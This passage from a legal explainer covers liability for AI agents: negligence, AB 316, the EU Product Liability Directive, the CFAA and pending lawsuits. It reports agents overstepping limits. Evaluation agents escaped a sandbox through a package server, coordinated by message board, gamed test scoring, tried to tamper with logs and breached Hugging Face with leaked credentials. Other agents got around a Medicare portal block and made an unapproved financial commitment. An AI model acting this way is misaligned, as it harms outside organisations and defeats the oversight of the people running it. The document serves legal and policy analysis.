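The claims against Y and the model developer have the opposite problem, which is that there are too many possible causes. The behaviour could come from the model's training, Y's design or the two together. Experts can read ordinary code if a court makes its owner hand it over. With a trained model, they would also have to examine the training data, and nobody can say definitively how many examples are enough to train a model properly.

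Some of the group therefore thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what went wrong. Others replied that courts have dealt with difficult evidence before and know how to divide blame. Both views may be right, but for different claimants. Z can perhaps afford experts, but a stranger who lost $2,000 to an identity thief can't sensibly spend $50,000 (both figures are made up) finding out whose training data was at fault, unless hundreds of victims share the cost.

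Y could also blame the thieves, because a deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation. Courts are less willing to accept this argument when the carelessness was dangerous because it could lead to that crime. Identity theft is the obvious danger when personal data leaks.

### Remoteness and the dispute over foreseeability

A defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable when it committed the breach. Y can argue that breaking into a cloud provider was a wildly disproportionate step for an assistant meant to book restaurants. IMDA explains that the answer depends on what exactly a defendant needs to foresee:

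- For a duty of care to exist, it must be foreseeable that someone could suffer harm.
- For the loss not to be too remote, the type of harm must be foreseeable.
- The manner in which the harm came about generally doesn't need to be foreseeable.

The leading case on harm that happens in an unforeseeable way is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which Britain's House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion wasn't.

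An agent's odd behaviour looks a lot like that explosion. One example in IMDA's paper is a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money, even though it couldn't have foreseen the theft.

The result depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", Y loses, because anyone who gives an agent a browser and access to a credit card should foresee it. If it is "exposure of strangers' files at a cloud provider", Y has a decent defence. IMDA concedes that the line between the type of harm and the manner in which it occurs can be fine.

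Some members of the group argued more broadly that everyone in the business knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that supplies or uses one has foreseen this and accepted the risk. They added that autonomy is a design choice, and that Y did not have to give its assistant a browser.

If this argument makes every harm foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on American tort law, Yao (2026) agrees that AI failures are foreseeable as a class, but thinks this only helps to establish that some duty exists, not to divide the blame between a developer and a user. The argument also doesn't make companies liable for every harm, because the claimant still has to prove a breach.

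Claimants will often have a simpler argument, which is that the harm was foreseeable from earlier incidents. PocketOS's agent got past a failed login with a token from an unrelated file, Alibaba's opened a connection around a firewall, and OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. A company that deploys an agent in late 2026 can't plausibly say that nobody imagined an agent might bypass access controls. Each published incident makes another type of harm foreseeable for later defendants. Claimants need the sweeping argument only when the type of harm is new. In those cases nobody may be liable, and lawmakers have to decide whether the victims should bear the loss.

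### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that the agent caused the harm on its own. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The operative text applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence, so it covers developers, providers, deployers and presumably Alice. None of them may argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and they may still show that someone else was partly at fault.

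The rule creates no new liability, and claimants still have to prove their case. They could, for example, rely on California's general principle, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. If Alice's case came before a Californian court, Y couldn't argue that the agent had decided alone to hack Z, but it could still argue that its tests were thorough, that nobody could have foreseen the hack, or that the model developer was to blame.

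The permitted arguments are close to the prohibited one. For example, the defense that "the agent ignored its instructions in a way that nobody could have foreseen" combines the two kinds. The statute doesn't define "autonomously", so judges will have to decide how much of that defense to allow.

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote AB 316, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". Baker Botts' description, "narrow but targeted", seems closer to the bill's likely effect, because a negligence claim still fails for lack of a breach when everyone in the chain took reasonable care.

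### The same accident at a company

In the working group's example, Alice is a private individual. In the following variation, which isn't in IMDA's paper, the user is a company that chose the task and granted the access.

Suppose a consulting firm uses an agent to book training courses for its 300 employees. The firm stores their details in a folder hosted by Z, gives the agent access to the folder, and lets it run overnight. Z's service goes down, the agent breaks into Z's systems, and strangers' files become public.

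The firm has more control over the agent than Alice had, which may help the strangers establish that it owed them a duty of care, even though it is no closer to them than she was. If its own employees' details leak too, the firm will find it hard to deny that it owed those employees a duty.

Breach is much easier to argue. The firm can't ask a court to judge it as a non-technical user, and as the deployer it decided what the agent could access and who would oversee it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, concludes from the paper that deployers will struggle to justify high-risk uses without safeguards beyond the developer's own, while routine tasks may need only light monitoring. This firm combined a routine-sounding task, booking courses, with an unrestricted browser and a time of night when nobody could answer the agent's questions. Unlike Alice, who had to sleep at some point, a company can decide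 whether anyone is on duty.

Whether the firm's carelessness caused the harm depends on how the agent got in. If it used an administrator's password the firm had left in a shared folder, the link is plain. If it exploited a flaw in Z's software, the firm will say that tighter permissions would have made no difference. The strangers could reply that the agent needed only the booking site and a read-only copy of the staff details, and couldn't have attacked Z with that access alone.

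The strangers therefore have a better claim against the firm than against Alice, but their claim might have been stronger still if a human clerk had broken into Z to make the booking. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't apply directly, and the strangers have to prove that the firm itself was careless. A company could then reduce its liability to outsiders by replacing a clerk with software. Courts may dislike that result enough to extend the rule to AI agents by analogy.

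### Strict liability

Under strict liability, third parties harmed by an agent would have to show that it caused their loss, but not who had been careless. In one version the group discussed, the model developer, the provider and the deployer would all be liable, and a claimant could choose which of them to sue. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Because disputes over how to divide it can take years, the law could require one company to compensate the victims first and recover the money from the others later.

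In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. English law has since held people liable without fault when something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour was similar to such an escape, while others didn't want to classify agents as dangerous things.

The main objection is that the potential liability has no obvious limit. An agent with a browser can reach almost any organisation in the world, so a small company can't estimate its worst case the way a reservoir owner can by finding out what lies downhill. It may therefore decide not to use or sell agents at all.

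Critics also say that strict liability weakens the incentive to take care, because it treats a company that invested in safeguards the same as one that didn't. This seems mostly wrong. A careful company causes fewer accidents and so pays less often. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing outsiders a loss of $1 million, and a safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would reduce this to 1%. (These figures are made up.) The average yearly harm is then 0.03 × $1 million = $30,000 without the safeguard and $10,000 with it. If courts treat leaving out the safeguard as negligent and every victim can prove it, the average yearly costs are:

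| | Company without safeguard | Company with safeguard | Victims, if the company has the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30,000 | $10,000 + $10,000 = $20,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The company saves money by buying the safeguard under either rule. They differ over who bears the remaining $10,000 of harm.

If carelessness is hard to prove, negligence provides the weaker incentive. Suppose only one victim in five can prove it. Under negligence, a company without the safeguard then pays an average of 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company saves money by leaving it out. This is a realistic worry because causation is so hard to prove in Alice's case. The calculation assumes that the company could pay $1 million. A company with $50,000 in the bank has less to fear from either rule.

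The objection is stronger for users. If Alice never had to pay for anything her agent did, she might not bother with her permission rule.

### Middle options

The group also discussed ways to limit strict liability, and an alternative that would still require fault but make it easier to prove. The effects on Alice's case are inferences from IMDA's brief descriptions.

| Option | Likely effect in Alice's case |
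|---|---|
| Strict liability only for high-risk uses | Booking a class is hardly high-risk, so Z and the strangers would have to prove negligence |
| A cap on the amount | Victims would be paid more easily, but after a large leak the money might not go far |
| A limit by distance, such as "one-hop, two-hop" | One hop might cover Z, and two hops the strangers whose files it held |
| Strict liability only for products sold to consumers | It would cover Alice's assistant, but not the same software in the consulting firm |
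| Presumptions that shift the burden of proof | Y might have to prove that its tests and controls were adequate |

Limiting strict liability to high-risk uses works poorly for general-purpose agents. In Alice's case, the task was trivial, and the danger came from what the agent could do. Presumptions deal more directly with the problem of evidence, because Y has the test results and the strangers don't. They wouldn't help the strangers when Y can show that it was careful.

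### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, including software, and sets presumptions about proof. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Many summaries, including those by IMDA and Hogan Lovells, give the date as "after 9 December" because the original text did. That wording left products first sold on 9 December under neither the new directive nor the old one, which continues to apply to products from before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by starting the new directive a day earlier, on 9 December.

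The adopted text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs explaining the rules. According to these, software is a product even when customers use it online, and AI providers count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Two of the recitals closely fit Y's case. According to them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, and it can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

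This removes much of the dispute about foreseeability, though manufacturers keep one related defence. They aren't liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. Y would struggle to prove this, since researchers have been publishing on disobedient agents for some time. Member states may also restrict the defence.

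The directive is much less generous about whose losses it covers. Only natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property, even if they also use it for work | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
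| Deleted or corrupted private data, such as family photos | Yes, including the cost of recovery |
| Deleted or corrupted data used for work, even partly | No |
| Purely financial loss, privacy infringements or discrimination | Not by themselves |
| A company's own losses | No |

Z gets nothing under the directive because it is a company. The strangers probably get nothing either, since the recitals distinguish a data leak from the destruction of data, and money lost to identity thieves is a purely financial loss. The strangers would have to rely on negligence, data protection law or a contract with Z. The car rental firms that lost three months of reservations at PocketOS would also get nothing under the directive, because they used the data for work.

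The directive will therefore rarely determine who pays for harm caused by agents that do office work, although its rule on unexpected behaviour fits them well. It matters more for agents that control machinery or handle people's private files.

The directive doesn't make a company liable for merely using a finished agent. But it counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a company that builds its own agent could be liable. A company could also be liable if it substantially modifies someone else's agent outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it in its risk assessment and it creates or increases a danger. Connecting a customer-service agent to factory equipment might count as a substantial modification, but rewriting its greeting wouldn't.

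Claimants also get help proving their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't need to explain how an AI system works internally to benefit from this presumption. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

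### The "Reasonable Agent" proposal

Yao would keep liability based on fault for most harm done by agents, but would make carelessness easier for a court to recognise. The proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard has four requirements:

1. Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and gets a person's confirmation. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
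2. When someone may rely on the agent's advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks, the system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The developer or deployer keeps records of instructions, tool calls and approvals that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A judge could check for these features in the code and logs without assessing a neural network. Yao also proposes that missing or selective records count against whoever controlled the logging, which would help the strangers in Alice's case.

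One of the four cases in *Acting with AI* comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

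Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal, leaves the methods to the contractor, and generally isn't liable for those methods. Heyneman wanted to get into Davos, and the agent chose sponsorship as the method. Responsibility would therefore shift to the developer, tool provider or deployer if they let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share responsibility if he had knowingly let the agent handle money or contracts without limits.

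The comparison is incomplete because a client can usually leave the methods to a contractor only because the contractor is liable for them, and software can't be liable. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable instead, which may be good policy but goes beyond the contractor rule. The case also provides little information about victims like the strangers in Alice's story, because most of the known loss fell on the user himself.

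The confirmation requirement addresses what went wrong, since Heyneman would surely have refused a $31,000 bill, but it would be difficult to build. The agent caused the trouble by agreeing to pay, not by paying, so a spending cap on his card would not have stopped it. Software would have had to recognise that the agent was about to make a financial commitment in writing. That probably takes another language model, which can also be wrong. A simpler rule, such as holding every message to a new contact until morning, would have worked, but it would have left Heyneman with a queue of drafts to review, which is roughly the work he was using an agent to avoid.

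Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against actual court decisions, and that people may get used to clicking "yes".

On its own, the contractor comparison could also encourage companies to give their agents vague instructions. A company that gives its agent detailed procedures resembles an employer, who controls the methods and is liable for harm they cause, while a company that only states a goal, such as "get us into Davos", resembles a client, who usually isn't liable. Yao partly avoids this problem by also holding deployers responsible for agents they leave unconstrained. Since companies usually set at least some of their agents' permissions themselves, few could claim to be only clients.

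## What if an agent enters another organisation's computers?

A negligence claim over Alice's agent, which broke into a cloud provider to book a class, depended on whether somebody had been careless. Breaking into a computer can also be a crime. Whether it violates anti-hacking laws mostly depends on who entered the system and whether they meant to. Both used to be fairly easy to establish, because a person had to break in. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of a government agency and of another AI company, though nobody had told them to.

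### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models, data and code. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

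The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The trouble had started two months earlier:

1. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed.
2. Later that month, agents began leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time.
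3. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the agents. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
4. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
5. On 8 July agents reached the internet again. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, and found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online.
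6. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 servers, and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, which owned the agents, noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

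Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this, writing that some early signals could have triggered a faster response and that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood in early July that the agents were communicating.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the investigation, which involved a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within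 four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Six days is short for an investigation of this size, and OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see, but their findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine, and the agent visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the site denied it access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

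| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
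| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all". OpenAI had known for at least 29 days by then. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours. Albanese's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email was sent. The government's own systems had failed to detect it. Duties to report a data breach generally fall on the organisation that holds the data, so they don't help much when only the intruder knows about the breach.

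According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The breach probably happened during training or testing. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Information Age describes an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But an earlier Information Age article says OpenAI was researching medical spending, so an employee could instead have been using the agent for ordinary work.

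Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Google reported unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The ICO has sent enquiries about recent incidents to companies including Meta. The Hugging Face breach and the cases at Anthropic and Google all arose in developers' own tests, so none involved a customer's agent breaking into another organisation's computers during office work.

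### What carries over to office work

A company that buys an agent also gets the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off in this case. OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because hundreds of agents attacking a website are fairly easy to notice. ExploitGym's tasks also involve hacking, which few employers ask agents to do.

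The spreadsheet and the Medicare research are more worrying because neither task called for hacking. Both were routine work that an analyst could give an agent. Each agent needed information, met a block, and treated the block as something to get around, much as the PocketOS agent did with its credential mismatch. Office agents often meet similar blocks, such as an expired link to a client's folder or a supplier's price list that requires a login. A company can deal internally with an agent that gets around the company's own restrictions, but it may have to explain a break-in if the agent gets around another organisation's.

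The agents that attacked Hugging Face also started with credentials that other people had left exposed. A consulting firm's inbox may well contain a few passwords that clients have sent. An agent that can search the inbox can find them, and it might use one to log in to a client's systems if that would help it complete its task.

Nobody has published a rate for this kind of behaviour in ordinary use. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Dividing that number by OpenAI's billions of runs gives very roughly one incident per 100,000 runs. A company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day would reach 100,000 tasks in a little over three months. The estimate is crude because it mixes two companies, counts suspected incidents of every kind, and comes mostly from runs without commercial safeguards.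 But it suggests that a company could use agents for months without a problem and still have one eventually.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which provides for criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a claimant has to show. The defendant must have:

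- intentionally accessed a computer
- without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to access
- and thereby obtained information
- from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet
- causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Authorisation depends mainly on whether the owner has closed off the information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, since he was entitled to see the record, whatever his reasons. The law firm Ropes & Gray also cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that collecting data anyone can see on a website isn't access without authorisation.

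By these standards, both of OpenAI's break-ins probably count as unauthorised. A leaked password doesn't give a stranger permission to use it. The Medicare portal was open to the public, so the agent could freely read the published figures, but it made the server carry out instructions that exposed other files. (An Australian prosecutor would rely on Australia's own hacking laws.)

Intent is a much bigger obstacle. Carelessness can be enough for a negligence claim, but the CFAA requires intentional access. The Act also covers damage to computers, and some of those offences cover reckless or even accidental damage. But somebody must still have deliberately entered the system or knowingly sent it something harmful.

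Courts infer a human burglar's intent from his actions, because people don't climb through windows by accident. Applied to an agent, the same reasoning would attribute intent to the software, which can't commit a crime. The people at OpenAI who started the ExploitGym runs wanted to measure hacking inside a sandbox and did not choose to enter anyone's computer. Neither does an analyst who asks an agent for figures on medical spending.

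Evidence about what the agents were "trying" to do is mixed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. Greenblatt found that agents tried to tamper with logs, which would suggest a guilty conscience in a person. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A lack of malice helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because the CFAA doesn't generally require malice. For example, a teenager who breaks into a bank's computer out of curiosity has still done it intentionally.

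A claimant's best evidence would be what people knew while they let the agent continue. Suppose an analyst reads in a log that her agent has logged into a client's system with an old password, and tells it to finish the report anyway. She has arguably chosen the agent's next entry, even though she didn't choose the first. OpenAI's position was less clear. Its staff knew by early July that agents had taken over an internal server, but this didn't make an attack on an outsider certain, and what OpenAI knew was spread across several teams. American courts disagree on whether a claimant can combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge.

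### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on whether the supplier of an agent "accesses" the websites its customers send it to. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. A customer can ask it to shop on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
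2. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
3. The customer's browser carries them out. It is the only thing that communicates with Amazon.

Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending.

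The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, and held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity probably had not accessed them, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The judges also worried that a broader reading could criminalise people for using an AI browser. The ruling concerns only Amazon's likelihood of success, and the case continues in the lower court.

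This helps suppliers, but by the same reasoning the deployer counts as the user. If a company sends an agent to a supplier's website, the company has probably accessed the website itself, just as an order from its purchasing agent is probably the company's order. That is usually harmless because the company has its own account and the supplier's permission to log in. But an employee who tells an agent to use a former client's password would struggle to blame the software.

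Websites can still ban agents in their terms of service, and the court left Amazon free to enforce its own terms. A company that ignores such a ban may be liable for breach of contract even if it hasn't hacked anyone. After hiQ's victory over LinkedIn, the lower court decided that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

### Agents that nobody sent

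The Ninth Circuit stressed that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The facts it relied on seem quite different from those of a case where an agent enters another organisation's computers on its own initiative.

| | Perplexity's Assistant | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | An office agent running in its provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person ask it to visit the site? | Yes | No | Possibly only to complete a task |
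| Where did the agent run? | In the customer's browser, with help from Perplexity's servers | On OpenAI's systems | On the provider's systems |
| Whose login did it use? | The customer's | Other people's | The company's, or whatever it finds |

Cooley thinks an AI company might count as having accessed a website if its servers contact the site or if it controls its agent more closely. Many office agents run in the provider's cloud, so this could apply to their providers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a company was liable after its systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, even though users had agreed to this.

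The legal effect of greater autonomy is harder to predict. It weakens the argument that the user accessed the website, because the user no longer directs each step. But that doesn't mean the provider accessed it, since nobody there chose the website either. If an agent isn't a person, and no person directed it to the Medicare portal, a court could conclude that nobody intentionally accessed the portal. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide this, because every visit in its case began with a customer who wanted to shop on Amazon.

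Courts could hold that anyone who starts an agent intends whatever it does to complete the task. That would make people liable for intrusions by their agents, but it would turn a law about deliberate hacking into a strict liability offence punishable by prison. Judges who were worried about customers shopping with an AI browser are unlikely to adopt that rule without legislation from Congress.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

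Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach. The lawsuit relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

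"Causes" fits the facts better than "accesses", because OpenAI plainly set the agents running. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and AB 316 doesn't help with that because it only takes away a defence. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's claim under the same statute would probably fail too, but California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

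LASST also has to explain why it can sue when the agents hacked Hugging Face, which isn't a party to the case. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. LASST is asking for an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

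In November, four more nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court, with a LASST lawyer among their counsel. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a long series of incidents, including a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It cites news coverage for several of them, but it is only the plaintiffs' account, which a court need not accept.

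The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, predates the breaches and accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of selling an unsafe product. Agents entered the case only with a motion on 28 September, although National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* presents the case as a second suit about hacking. In the motion, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and cited the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents as evidence. It also asked for several measures unrelated to agents, such as keeping minors off ChatGPT. Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such restraints, but Altman's calls for regulation don't amount to agreeing to an injunction against his own company. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request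 but no ruling on it.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for information) on 14 October. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency reportedly also wants testimony from top executives.

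These demands don't accuse either company of breaking the law. If the FTC sues, it will probably argue that a company misled customers about safety or failed to take reasonable precautions. It won't need to prove that anyone intended to hack. A company that sells an agent to its own customers and advertises it as secure could face the same argument.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. This is his view of what the law should achieve, and it doesn't address agents doing office work.

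### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would fill the gap in the CFAA. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would:

- apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage
- make developers liable, in criminal as well as civil cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards
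- let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers who commit or attempt hacking offences.

Nobody would have to show that a person chose the break-in. The first provision presumably concerns the operator's own recklessness, because software can't be reckless in the legal sense of knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Hawley likewise said in an op-ed that users would be liable if they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

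The bill is still a proposal. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), published on 9 November, discusses what would happen "if it passes". If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, which makes quick passage unlikely.

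Hawley's main argument is that agents are products, and that companies pay when their faulty products hurt people. He expects developers to train agents more carefully if they are liable for what the agents do. The White House's "morally binding" safety pledge is a weak alternative. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it as unenforceable at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The Medicare case also supports Hawley, because under present law OpenAI may have risked more harm to its reputation by reporting the break-in than it risked in court by causing it.

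Opponents worry that heavy liability would slow American companies down while China catches up. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) also objects in principle, comparing the bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use one of their cars to get away. The comparison works when a criminal uses an agent to attack someone, but it fails for Hugging Face because the agent acted on its own, with no criminal directing it.

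The worry about China is harder to assess. Liability raises costs, and a developer facing prison might withhold useful products or severely limit what they can do. But accidents slow companies down too. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents' break-ins, even though no such law was in place.

A better objection is that the standard for developers is vague for a criminal law. Any developer of an advanced model now has reason to know that it can hack, so liability would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were "reasonable". Engineers don't yet agree on which safeguards are reasonable, and the answer changes every few months. Such vagueness is more acceptable when a court awards damages than when it sends someone to prison. Congress could answer much of this objection by keeping civil liability for missing safeguards and reserving criminal penalties for people who knew what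 their agents were doing.

The provision for operators is easier to defend, and it is the one that would affect most companies. A consulting firm whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a statistics portal once has probably not been reckless. But if the firm finds the break-in in its logs, leaves the agent's access unchanged and runs it again the next night, it would struggle to claim that it didn't know the risk.

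## How do contracts and insurance divide the loss?

A company whose AI agent harms someone will usually want the agent's provider or its own insurer to pay part of the cost. How much either owes depends mostly on contracts and insurance policies the company accepted before the accident, often without negotiating them.

### Warranties, disclaimers, caps and indemnities

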